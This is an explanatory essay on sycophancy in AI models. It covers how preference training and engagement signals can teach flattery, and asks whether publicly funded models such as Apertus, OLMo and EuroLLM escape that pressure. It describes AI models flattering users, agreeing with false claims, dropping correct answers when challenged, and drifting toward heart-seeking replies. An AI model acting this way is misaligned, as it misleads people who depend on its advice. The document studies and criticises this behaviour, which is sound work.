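# Publicly Funded AI Models as Advisers: Does Removing the Profit Motive Remove Flattery?

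## What counts as flattery in an AI assistant, and how training can reward it

In AI research, sycophancy, or flattery, is an assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or give way to a user when the facts or the user's own interests call for correction. Assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to produce text of their own. People ask these assistants about symptoms, debts, quarrels and career plans, and being told what they want to hear on any of these subjects can harm them.

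Most widely used assistants belong to companies that earn money when people subscribe or keep coming back. Some governments, universities and non-profit organisations propose, or already run, models that need neither subscriptions nor advertising, and one hope is that this would remove any reason for flattery. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how models come to flatter. A company's wish for returning customers is one possible cause. Another is the ordinary training method, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, and a ministry can use that method as easily as a company can.

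AI researchers borrowed the term "sycophancy" from human conduct. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) recounts that in 2021 Ajeya Cotra compared some AI systems to people who do whatever makes someone happy in the short term. Perez and colleagues then used the word for models that repeat a user's preferred answer, and Sharma and colleagues for answers that match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. The terminology is still not quite settled. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that Lim and Lee changed "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of a paper.

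The word "flattery" can mislead because it suggests that a language model, like a courtier, flatters on purpose to get something. The model has nothing to gain, and *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) traces its flattery to training data, optimisation goals and design choices. Any motive therefore has to lie with the people who make those choices, or with the people whose judgments they use.

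### Agreement, politeness, warmth and flattery

In an invented case, a woman plans to leave a salaried job and deliver lunches to offices. She will charge €8 a lunch and spend €9 on each, and she expects to make a profit once enough people order. She has asked forty nearby offices, and thirty told her they have nowhere good to eat. She sends the plan to an AI assistant, says she is excited, and asks for an opinion.

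A polite answer thanks her for the detail and explains that the plan loses €1 on every lunch, so 400 orders a day would lose ten times as much as 40. A warm answer begins with how hard it is to leave a safe job, then goes through the same arithmetic. An answer can also agree with her where she is right, telling her that thirty offices out of forty is decent evidence of demand while also explaining the problem with the price. The flattering answer calls the plan bold and well researched and tells her to trust her instincts. An answer can be flattering without compliments. Ten tips for finding more customers would fail her just as badly, since more customers would mean larger losses.

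Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, turn this intuition into a test with three conditions. A response is sycophantic if the user gives a cue, such as a belief, a hope or a claim to expertise, the response moves toward that cue, and the movement damages what they call epistemic integrity, which covers grounding in fact, scrutiny of premises, honest uncertainty and correction where it is due. The would-be caterer's excitement is a cue whichever answer she receives. The warm answer acknowledges her excitement and keeps the arithmetic, so it counts as appropriate empathy. The answer with ten tips accepts without comment her premise that volume will rescue the business, so it is sycophantic even though each tip may be true. Li and colleagues have so far tried the test only in a pilot of 48 items.

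Someone still has to decide what correction each case called for. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) first label each of the user's claims (valid, invalid, contested, unverifiable and so on), then place the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Their automated grader flags "inappropriate agreement" only when the response fails to challenge a claim that warranted correction, and it matched the majority of three human labellers on 275 of 299 items. Strongly challenging a valid claim is treated as a different error, so a model that challenged every claim would get a very good score on this measure despite being a poor adviser.

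Companies define flattery in much the same way. In the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks that the factual content of an answer stay the same however the user phrases the question, and it rules out white lies. One example involves a user's haiku that doesn't follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The two sample replies are equally friendly, but only the acceptable one mentions the syllables. Publishing such rules does not guarantee that a model will follow them. In October 2026, OpenAI was still adjusting GPT-6 in ChatGPT to reduce overly flattering language, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

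### Three forms of the behaviour

Agreeing with a false claim is the easiest form of flattery to measure. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who says that 18 − 12 = 5. A model that agrees is sycophantic, but it would not be if the user had said 6. The study counts only questions that the model answers correctly when they are worded neutrally, because otherwise ignorance would look like flattery. It also treats praise of the user as a separate behaviour from false agreement, which is a reason to doubt that fixing one would automatically fix the other.

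A model may also start with the correct answer and drop it when the user objects. Testers check for this by asking a question and then challenging the answer, sometimes just with "Are you sure?" Some researchers count every change of answer as sycophancy, but a model that barely favoured its first answer might change it out of uncertainty, as a person would. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) therefore measures conformity as a function of the model's uncertainty. Li and colleagues exclude revisions that respond to better evidence. A fair test needs a question that the model first answered with confidence and an objection that contains no new information.

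An assistant can also flatter by endorsing the user's conduct or self-image, for example by telling someone that they handled a quarrel well or have a gift for business. There is no answer key for judging such praise. Cheng and colleagues built a benchmark for it called ELEPHANT, based on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the favourable self-image that people try to maintain around others. *PARROT* (2025) summarises their work: they put 10,404 queries to 11 models and looked for emotional validation, indirectness, acceptance of the user's framing and inconsistent moral endorsement. The models affirmed users far more than people did when giving advice. This form of flattery probably matters most for an adviser, because few requests for advice have one right answer.

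### From text predictor to assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns from trillions of words of text to predict what comes next. It can then continue almost any text plausibly, so it can produce either a candid or a gushing reply to a bad business plan.

The later stages of training are called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example requests with good answers and train it to imitate them. Next they collect preference data, which are records of which answer a paid annotator, a user, or another language model chose from two or more options. Developers use these records to train a reward model, whose only function is to score any answer it is given.

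The usual way to get from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write *x* for the conversation so far and *r* for the score. The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is then the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

If the two replies have equal scores, the probability that a rater picks A is 50 percent. A one-point lead for A raises it to about 73 percent, and a two-point lead to about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If raters picked the encouraging reply to weak business plans 60 percent of the time, the reward model would learn to score that reply about 0.4 points higher than the alternative. The formula has no term for truth or the user's interests, so these affect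 the scores only to the extent that they affected the raters' choices.

In the optimisation stage, the assistant produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty that grows as the assistant's answers drift from those the starting model would have given. Without a restraint like this, a model can learn odd ways to score highly. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Meta model partly on users' heart reactions and found that giving hearts too much weight led it to end conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

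The drift penalty limits how far a model moves, whatever the direction. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the consequence. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the whole procedure of preference data, reward model and optimisation.) In the ideal case training multiplies the starting probability of each answer *y* by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

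$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

β is the strength of the optimisation, and a weaker drift penalty means a larger β. Suppose the starting model gives the caterer the encouraging reply 20 percent of the time and a candid one otherwise, and the encouraging reply has the 0.4-point advantage described above. Its share rises to about 27 percent when β is 1, about 65 percent when β is 5 and about 93 percent when β is 10, even though the raters favoured it by no more than 60 to 40. Moderate optimisation changes little if the starting model almost never gives the encouraging reply. The figures in this example are invented, and the lean that researchers find in real preference data is modest and uneven.

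Training can also build people's approval into a model without reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the assistant from the recorded pairs without a separate reward model. Supervised fine-tuning can also incorporate approval. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions. The team generated several candidate answers to each real request, used a reward model to pick the highest-scoring one, and trained the characters to imitate the selected answers.

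### Rater approval, user approval and retention

At least three signals are called "human feedback" or used alongside it, though discussions of flattery often treat them as one.

| Signal | Who produces it | What it records | Where it can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater approval | People whom the developer recruits or pays | Which answer is better, usually under written instructions | Preference data; choice and rewriting of example answers |
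| User approval | People using the product | Thumbs, hearts, votes between two answers | Reward models; choice of example answers; comparison of versions before release |
| Retention or revenue | Users through their behaviour over days or weeks, which the developer counts | Whether people return, subscribe or view advertisements | Mostly indirectly: which signals to train on, what to ask raters, which version to release |

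The people who rate an assistant's responses are usually not the people who need its advice. For HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses as if they had written the request themselves. For another dataset, Community Alignment, annotators in five countries compared four responses at a time. Raters gain nothing when a user returns, but their instructions can still introduce a commercial aim. Nie and colleagues report that Meta's annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were, and that those rankings supplied the main reward in training.

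User approval comes from people with a real stake in the answer, but only a few of them give it, and only at particular moments. Han and colleagues found that about one message in a thousand received a heart, often at the end of a conversation that closed happily. When they gave hearts a weight of 0.3 in training, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, hearts rose by 28 percent in a live trial. The model's tone became bubblier, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell somewhat. OpenAI has also trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, as it explained after a flattering update to its GPT-4o model in 2025. Collecting user approval and training on it don't require paying customers. On Chatbot Arena, an open website, visitors compare two models' answers and vote without having to subscribe to either model.

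Retention is harder to train on because a user's return can't be attributed to any one answer, so developers look for a substitute. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who already liked the product may have been more likely both to click hearts and to return.

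Developers can also select for retention when they choose which version to release. Meta tested each new version of its chat characters on a random share of users for seven days and compared how many engaged and how much. Answers that score higher for approval do not always increase engagement. A reward model trained on user traffic preferred the twelfth version's answers to the previous version's about 71 percent of the time, an unusually high figure, yet depth of engagement fell by 2.9 percent in the live test. Nie and colleagues attribute the drop to over-optimisation against the reward model. A developer with no revenue to protect can drop the engagement test without loss, but it still needs a way to tell better answers from worse ones, and the common methods rely on raters or users.

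## What a public option for AI is, tested on existing models

A public option is a service that a public body provides or guarantees, at a fixed or zero price, alongside private ones. The phrase became common in the United States in 2009, when the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have let people buy health insurance from a government plan instead of a private company. The Senate dropped the plan, and the law President Obama signed in 2010 does not include it. An older example is postal banking. From 1911 to 1967 Americans could keep savings at the post office, which guaranteed their deposits at a time when private banks often failed. The US Postal Service is also a public option. It carries a letter anywhere in the country for one price, and its parcel service competes with UPS and FedEx.

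A public option can still depend on its customers' money. The Postal Service pays for its operations almost entirely from postage, and the 2009 bill required the government insurance plan to cover its costs from premiums. Private companies can also run a public option. Washington State has had what it calls a public option in health insurance since 2021, and private insurers run the plans under contracts with the state. An AI model could therefore be a public option in the ordinary sense and still need paying users or belong to a company.

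### What proponents mean by public AI

Public AI, a related idea with more conditions, means AI models and services that are publicly accessible, publicly accountable and built for public purposes. Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir describe it in *Policy 101* as AI that governments and non-profit organisations design and deploy, with oversight, for public benefit. Government, which provided the older public options, is therefore only one of several possible providers of public AI.

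Proponents also disagree about how much the state should do. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025) compares three proposals. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research centre, wants the government to fund, own and operate the computers, data and models, and to regulate private AI companies like utilities. Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, wants a mixture of public, civic and commercial projects, so that neither large companies nor governments can decide AI's future alone. The Public AI Network, an advocacy group, sets three minimum requirements: public access, public accountability (including a clear public purpose) and permanent public goods. Permanence means the public keeps control of what it helped to build, even if private interests would prefer otherwise.

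Sieker and colleagues combine these proposals into their own test, under which a public system is open to everyone, serves public goals, and is under some form of public control. All three criteria matter because a company can use an open model for private ends, and a closed private system can serve a public goal. Control can mean oversight or funding, so state ownership isn't required. Few existing systems, if any, meet all three criteria, so Sieker and colleagues rank AI projects on six levels of publicness. Their example for the top level is Alia, a language model for Spanish and Spain's four co-official languages. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a public research institution, built it on its own supercomputer.

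These definitions leave two gaps that matter for flattery. They do not rule out charging users, since the Network asks only that access be affordable, and they do not cover how a developer should choose between a candid answer and a pleasing one. A model could meet every requirement and still learn from raters who prefer encouragement. Accountability might help, because overseers who wanted a franker model could demand one, but they would first have to notice the problem.

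Supporters compare public AI with respected institutions. The World Economic Forum's *Public AI infrastructure* (2025) mentions public broadcasters, the physics laboratory CERN and the US defence research agency DARPA. CERN can do its research without a public audience, but the BBC has always needed one, and in its early years its funding depended on how many radios people bought. A public AI adviser would be closer to the BBC in this respect, because it has little value if nobody consults it.

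### Open, national, non-profit or free

People sometimes call a model "public" because it is open, state-owned, run by a non-profit or free to use. A model can have any one of these traits without the others.

A model has open weights if its developer publishes the learned numbers that determine its answers, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The companies Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have all published weights. Sieker and colleagues consider these models public only to a limited extent because the developers disclose too little about their training data and processes. Even a public model's weights may come with conditions. To download version 1.5 of Apertus, a model from Swiss public institutions, users must log in to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and accept the terms of access.

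A nationally owned service can still have commercial motives. The Swiss Confederation owns a majority of Swisscom, a telecommunications company and strategic partner of the initiative behind Apertus, but Swisscom is listed on the stock exchange, sells services and pays dividends. A government can also run a model for its own work without offering the public an adviser. The canton of Ticino, for example, uses Apertus in an in-house service that translates sensitive government documents.

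Non-profit status restricts what an organisation can do with a surplus. It doesn't stop the organisation from selling subscriptions or advertising, and it doesn't make the directors answerable to voters.

The fact that a model is free is weak evidence about its provider's motives. In June, Michigan Public (2026) reported that OpenAI let people send ChatGPT's default model ten messages every five hours for free, then moved them to a weaker model. Subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan get far more messages. OpenAI has a financial reason to please free users, since some may start paying.

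A government can also pay for or negotiate free access to a private model for its citizens. Malta and OpenAI agreed in May to bring ChatGPT Plus to all Maltese citizens, together with a course in AI literacy (OpenAI, 2026). This is similar to Washington State's insurance arrangement, in which a public body secures access to a private product. It could count as a public option if Malta keeps guaranteeing access, but OpenAI still owns the model and decides how it is trained.

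### Apertus and the services that offer it

Apertus is probably the best-known attempt at a public model. Researchers at EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The first version came out in September 2025. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, also accepts images and audio, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). The team publishes the model's training data, code and methods as well as its weights.

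The Swiss public pays for this work mainly by employing researchers and providing the Alps supercomputer in Lugano. In one funding round, the Swiss AI Initiative, the programme that includes Apertus, gave large research projects 8.5 million hours on graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich leads the Apertus project with Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL. Their universities depend on the federal government, so voters have some influence over the project, though it is quite indirect.

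The universities have no subscriptions to protect. They release Apertus under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets companies use it commercially for free. Schlag says the aim is to provide trustworthy AI that organisations can build on, not to compete with the most advanced private models. Ibrahim (2026) reported in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus had passed four million downloads by September 2026 but was still weak on important tasks.

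Most people who want advice cannot download a language model themselves, so other organisations put Apertus into services the public can use. Their motives differ from the universities'. Swisscom, which the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* website names as a strategic partner, offers the model on its AI platform for businesses. Proton, a Swiss company that sells subscriptions to private email and other services, added version 1.5 to its assistant Lumo in September 2026. Anchisi (2026) notes in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* that the arrangement also gives the researchers feedback from real use.

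Suppose the would-be caterer who loses €1 on every lunch shows her plan to Apertus through Lumo. The universities earn nothing if she likes the answer, but Proton may earn money if she becomes a subscriber. Proton can influence the answer through the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, and the Apache licence would also allow it to train the model further. It could use either method to introduce flattery, though a company that sells privacy might decide that candour suits its customers better. The universities' funding does not determine which it chooses, because the universities do not control the service.

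### A non-profit that runs other people's models

The Public AI Inference Utility is a website where people can chat with models from public institutions. It opened in September 2025 with Apertus and SEA-LION, a model from Singapore, and has offered Apertus 1.5 since July 2026. Metagov, a US non-profit, operates the site. Public AI's *About us* names Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation as its funders and compares the project to "a BBC for AI". Unlike the BBC, the project has no public charter or licence fee. Since no public body guarantees the service, it is better described as a non-profit's website for using public models than as a public option.

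Running a model costs money every time someone asks a question, while publishing its weights does not. The utility's commercial ties come mostly from this expense. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) explained that donated processor time and "advertising subsidies" supported free access. The team hoped that states and institutions would provide stable funding later, and it was also developing an advertising-supported business model and higher tiers called Plus and Pro. Users might get access to these tiers by paying a subscription or by contributing data, as volunteers contribute to Wikipedia. In autumn 2025 Public AI was preparing Plus for contributors only. These plans indicate that a non-profit without a secure public budget may turn to the revenue sources that companies use, though they do not establish that users see advertising.

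The current rules remove some of the usual motives. Under Public AI's *Terms and Privacy*, Metagov promises never to sell or rent personal data, and it asks for consent before adding a conversation to its public collection of training data. It may still give its partners combined statistics on how many users return and how they engage. Any service needs to know whether people use it, and measuring retention is very different from training a model to increase it. But Metagov could also use these figures to help persuade donors that their computing power is well used, which would give the non-profit its own reason to want users to return.

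Some of those donors are large technology companies. Public AI's *Become an Inference Partner* said the launch showed that public AI "can be done outside the orbit of big tech". By 2026 Public AI listed Amazon Web Services and Intel as partners, alongside public supercomputing centres in Germany and Australia, and credited Amazon and Intel staff with helping it operate at national scale. Amazon doesn't earn subscription revenue when a user returns to the site. It more likely benefits from publicity and future cloud customers, which give it little reason to care whether Apertus praises someone's business plan.

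It is less clear who decides how the assistant behaves than who pays for it. The universities train Apertus, Metagov chooses which models to offer, and the site invites national communities to choose a system prompt for their country. A Swiss community could tell the model to challenge weak plans, or ask for a warmer tone and get more flattery as well. Metagov's terms describe the service as mainly for research and education and warn users not to treat answers as medical, legal or financial advice.

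### Current AI and its budget

Current AI, a non-profit that began at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, is the organisation that most openly claims to be building a public option. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, wants AI to be available to anyone for free, like the World Wide Web (Stanciuc, 2026, *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*).

Accounts of Current AI's funding can mislead because they mix money already committed with money it hopes to raise. Its launch announcement, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership to promote public interest AI* (2025), put the initial investment at $400 million. Fortune (2025) reported that the organisation wanted to raise $2.5 billion over five years. An article on the EPFL AI Center's website later described it as "mobilizing $2.5 billion", which could suggest that it already had the money.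 In July 2026 commitments were still only a little above $400 million, or about 16 percent of the target. Current AI had awarded $3.2 million in grants by then, less than 1 percent of the commitments.

The French government provided €100 million. Other funders include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Salesforce and Google. Stanciuc names Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, as a backer. The launch announcement lists nine countries as partners, including Chile, Kenya and Switzerland. Bdeir stresses that the companies are funders, not investors, so they do not expect a financial return. Current AI therefore has no shareholders who profit when people use its products more. But Google and Salesforce sell their own AI products, and Current AI hopes to raise another $2.1 billion, so it has to keep its existing funders reasonably happy.

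Current AI's first product came from AI Potluck, a 12-month project to assemble an easy-to-use AI product from open-source parts. Contributors built the prototype, a chatbot called Alpha Chat, in seven weeks. It runs on Apertus, which Current AI chose after an independent evaluation of openness, governance, training data origins and language coverage. The EPFL AI Center's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* states that Current AI and its partners operate Alpha Chat, and that EPFL manages neither the service nor its users' data. The project's website, AI Potluck's *AI built and owned by the public*, uses "owned" loosely, because anyone can reuse open-source parts but the operators decide how the chatbot works.

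Alpha Chat's designers chose not to use some common ways of holding people's attention. The chatbot doesn't pose as a person or encourage users to stay as long as possible. It shows them how much time and energy they have used and lets them delete all their data with one click. These features address the retention incentive more directly than any funding arrangement could, but they cannot undo what Apertus learned in training. If Apertus tended to praise weak business plans, Alpha Chat would probably do so too, perhaps in a less chatty style, unless its operators acted to counter that tendency.

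### OLMo and EuroLLM

OLMo is as open as Apertus, but it comes from a non-profit, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), rather than a public institution. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up Ai2 in 2014, and private wealth paid for the institute's early work. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation promised Ai2 $75 million and the chipmaker Nvidia promised it $77 million to build open AI models for science. Ai2 publishes OLMo's data, code and weights, so outside researchers can study how the model came to behave as it does.

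Sieker and colleagues place OLMo on the second-highest of their six levels. They keep it off the top level because Ai2 trained it on Google's computers and worked with Google to offer it on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. The ranking seems generous, since Ai2 answers to its own board, although public research money now gives the government some influence. Ai2 doesn't need to turn OLMo's users into subscribers. Google has a commercial interest in companies renting computers to run models, and Nvidia benefits from higher demand for chips, but neither interest requires OLMo to flatter anyone.

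EuroLLM is more clearly publicly funded than it is a public service. A group of European universities and companies, including the translation company Unbabel, developed it to cover all 24 official EU languages. The EU's research programme supported the work, and the group trained the model on MareNostrum 5, the publicly funded supercomputer in Barcelona that was also used to train Alia. The developers released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. Because the consortium sets the model's direction, it is accountable through its research grants and the partners' own institutions.

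EuroLLM is a set of weights, so someone has to host it before a person can ask it about a lease or a rash. Software that Public AI built with help from Amazon and Intel staff now helps with hosting. Each host can choose its own terms, as with Apertus. The companies in the consortium may also use what they learned to improve products they sell. This gives them a reason to want a model that translates well, which is much easier to check than whether it gives candid advice.

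### Two cases that test the definition

A town library could download one of Meta's Llama models, run it on its own computers and let residents use it for free. The library would pay for the service, the town council would oversee it, and nobody would profit when a resident returned. This would look like a public option to residents, but Meta would have trained the model, chosen the preference data and decided how the assistant should sound. The library's copy would have any flattery that the model had learned from those choices.

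Companies can have sound commercial reasons to give a model away. Sieker and colleagues describe how Meta released PyTorch, a tool for building AI systems, and kept a leading role in its developer community. Meta's licence for Llama also protects its position by requiring any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. None of this proves that Llama flatters people more than Apertus does. The public sector also plays a different role in each service. The library, a public body, serves Llama, which Meta trained, while Proton is a company that uses Apertus, a model trained by public institutions, in Lumo. Anyone testing the effect of public funding would have to specify whether they mean funding for training a model or for serving it.

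OpenAI presents a different difficulty because it began as the kind of organisation that people now propose as an alternative to it. Its founders set it up in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory to develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They announced $1 billion in commitments, but the non-profit received only about $130 million in donations, and its researchers needed ever larger computers. In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investment but capped investors' profits, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and introduced the chatbot's first subscription plan a few months later.

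OpenAI's non-profit still controlled the business in April 2025, when OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o and then withdrew it. In a restructuring that October, the main business became a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a stake of about 26 percent and the power to appoint the company's directors. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes the company's charter, which still says its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity, alongside similar commitments from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

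OpenAI's history shows that an organisation can keep its stated founding purpose while its source of money changes, and that the cost of computing can cause this change without anyone setting out to exploit users. Not all non-profits become businesses; Ai2 is older than OpenAI and has remained a non-profit. Public institutions with their own supercomputers have some protection against the pressure of computing costs. The Public AI Inference Utility has less, because it uses donated processors and plans to introduce paid tiers.

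### Which incentives are missing and which remain

The table separates the developer's own position from that of the organisations around it. The remaining incentives are possible sources of pressure, but most have no known effect on a model's answers.

| Case | Commercial incentives it lacks | Commercial incentives that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | The universities sell no subscriptions or advertising and charge no licence fee | Proton and Swisscom can earn money from services that use it |
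| Public AI Inference Utility | No shareholders; no sale of personal data | Plans for advertising and paid tiers; dependence on computing power from donors that include technology companies |
| Current AI and Alpha Chat | No investors who expect a return; no design aim of prolonging use | Google and Salesforce are funders with AI products of their own; Current AI needs to raise more money |
| OLMo | Ai2 has no shareholders and does not depend on subscriptions to the model | Google sells cloud computing; Nvidia is a funder that sells chips |
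| EuroLLM | Public research funding and a public supercomputer; no licence fee | Companies in the consortium can apply the work to their products; hosts set their own terms |
| A company's open-weight model in a public library | The library has no revenue from returning users | The company trained the model and may gain customers, developers or influence by giving it away |
| OpenAI | At its founding, no investors and no product to sell | Today, investors, subscriptions and a free service that can attract subscribers |

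## The argument that public funding removes the reason to flatter

If companies build flattering assistants because they earn money when users return, a developer that earns nothing from its users should have no reason to build one. This is perhaps the most attractive reason to expect candid advice from a public model, but people who argue for public AI rarely mention flattery. They want wider access to AI, more public control over it and less power for a handful of large companies. They also criticise commercial incentives, but usually for other harms.

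### What the proposals ask for

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders were among the first to use the phrase "public AI". In *Build AI by the People, for the People* (2023), they called on the US government to fund and direct a programme to build models that anyone could reuse. A single training run for a competitive model then cost more than $100 million, which both large companies and governments could afford. Schneier and Sanders rejected the alternative of the government buying or licensing companies' models, partly because the public would have no control over how the companies trained them. They also didn't think non-profits could replace a public programme, because donors and leaders change, and they gave OpenAI as the example.

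*An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) made a similar case to AI researchers. It defined public AI as publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. The provider might resemble a national health service, or a group of libraries that help people use several models. The paper also warned against replacing "Anthropic" with "Department of Commerce" in the terms of service and leaving everything else the same.

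Later proposals differ mainly in how much the state would do. *How Public AI Can Strengthen Democracy* (Sanders, Schneier and Eisen, 2024) proposed a federal agency called the Centers for AI Services, named after the agency that runs US public health insurance. The new agency would be about the size of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion. It would build general-purpose models and perhaps a basic chatbot, while companies could still make customised assistants. People might therefore still get their most personal advice from a private product built on a public model, as they do when they use Apertus through Proton's Lumo.

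The Public AI Network asked for public investment in computing power, data and models, and for public utilities that would offer consumers a complete service. Sieker and colleagues set policymakers the more modest goal of keeping at least one fully open-source model close in capability to the best proprietary ones. *European Public AI* (Tarkowski and Sieker, 2026), a sequel about the European Union, asked for a family of open models under democratic control.

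Money for training a model does not cover everything that makes it useful, so Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, want public funding for running models, for post-training and for "data flywheels", in which people's use of a model produces data that developers use to improve it. Post-training and flywheels matter for flattery because post-training is where people's preferences enter a model, and a flywheel can easily collect thumbs-up clicks. Tan and colleagues want to stop useful feedback from being scattered across separate services and to let researchers see more of it, but they do not discuss which preferences a public developer should train on.

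The most ambitious plan is in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, August 2026), which argues that the government should take over both companies if investors lose faith in them. Research would move to something like the national laboratories, overseen by Congress. Local or regional utilities would run the data centres and charge for their use, so even a nationalised ChatGPT might depend on its customers' money.

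### What they say about incentives

Mozilla's *Creating a public counterpoint for AI* (2024) called for a parallel AI ecosystem "that can run on non-commercial incentives". This phrase comes closest to the hope of an assistant with no motive to please, but in context it is about which projects receive money. Mozilla's examples of neglected work include detecting illegal mines and matching cancer patients to clinical trials, and its overview of the accompanying paper predicts that a purely commercial system will favour a narrow set of profitable applications. Nik Marda, who worked on AI governance at Mozilla, gave Tech Brew (2024) a further reason for a parallel ecosystem, which was that the industry was becoming more concentrated and more closed. A developer could agree with all of this and still train its clinical-trial assistant on the answers patients liked best.

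In *Public AI: Infrastructure for the Common Good* (2024), the Public AI Network argued that private capital locks developers into harmful long-term incentives, even if they start with good intentions, because investors eventually want their money back. Companies offer cheap or free services to attract users, then raise prices or lower quality once the users depend on them. The Network expected fact-checking and safety work to be among the first things companies cut under financial pressure. It also quoted the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who compared corporations to AIs whose built-in objective is "to make money".

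Schneier and Sanders came closer to the subject of advice in their 2023 essay. They predicted that using AI in the late 2020s would be like having a butler who hears every want and fear, never forgets, and secretly works for a corporation. They were concerned with surveillance and hidden influence rather than flattery, though a disloyal butler might well flatter. Their 2026 essay gives a concrete example of such influence when it says that a public model would never take advertisers' money to promote particular brands.

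Paid promotion and flattery are different faults, and public funding might cure paid promotion without curing flattery. An assistant can recommend a sponsor's oven while rudely telling the user that her kitchen is out of date. If nobody can pay for recommendations, the bias toward sponsors has no source. Flattery may have a source besides the developer's income, because the user may like it.

Public ownership does not always remove the profit motive. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50 percent of the stock in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, replied that a government with such a stake would want the companies to grow, and might help them by relaxing regulations or tolerating the exploitation of users. They pointed to Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund holds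 large stakes in oil companies without, in their view, making those companies greener. A separate public model would avoid this problem. Tarkowski and Sieker criticise commercial AI as designed to maximise shareholder value, but they include a majority public stake in successful innovations among the possible forms of public control. If Sanders and Schneier are right, such a stake could bring back the incentive that public AI is meant to remove.

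### Flattery and advice in the proposals

Schneier and Sanders do not mention flattery in their essays on public AI, nor do Vincent and colleagues, Tan and colleagues or the Public AI Network in their papers, or Mozilla in its announcement. These sources discuss advice mostly as a service that many people cannot afford. The Network notes that the market would probably price new medical or legal services as luxuries, and it suggests a publicly funded "Doctor AI" that could extend care to underserved people. Free legal advice would certainly help someone who can't afford a lawyer, but it would help her much less if the adviser told her that a hopeless case was strong, and wider access would spread that mistake to more people.

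Some of the proposals could even make user approval more important. The Network hopes public utilities will give people more of what they want, and asks developers to change direction in response to public feedback. Vincent and colleagues list learning from citizens' interactions as a possible democratic input, alongside public hearings and votes. Relying on feedback makes good sense when deciding which languages a model should cover or what data it may use, but less sense for a single piece of advice, because the person giving the feedback may be the one who needs correcting.

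Sanders and colleagues show the most interest in the training process. They want democratic oversight of the data developers use, the feedback that aligns a model with human wishes, and the interests it should put first. They also accept that AI probably cannot please everybody. But their complaint about feedback concerns working conditions, such as those of Kenyan gig workers who rated disturbing material for low pay. Better wages and legal protection would be fairer to these workers but would not change which answers they or anyone else prefer.

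Schneier (2026) blamed flattery on the profit motive in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, a blog post published in April. He discussed a study whose participants trusted flattering answers more than balanced ones, said they were more likely to return to the flattering AI, and could not tell which answers were flattering. He concluded that "Corporate for-profit decisions are why these systems are sycophantic". He proposed regulation as the remedy and did not suggest that a public model would behave better. He has not argued that public funding cures flattery in his essays on public AI either.

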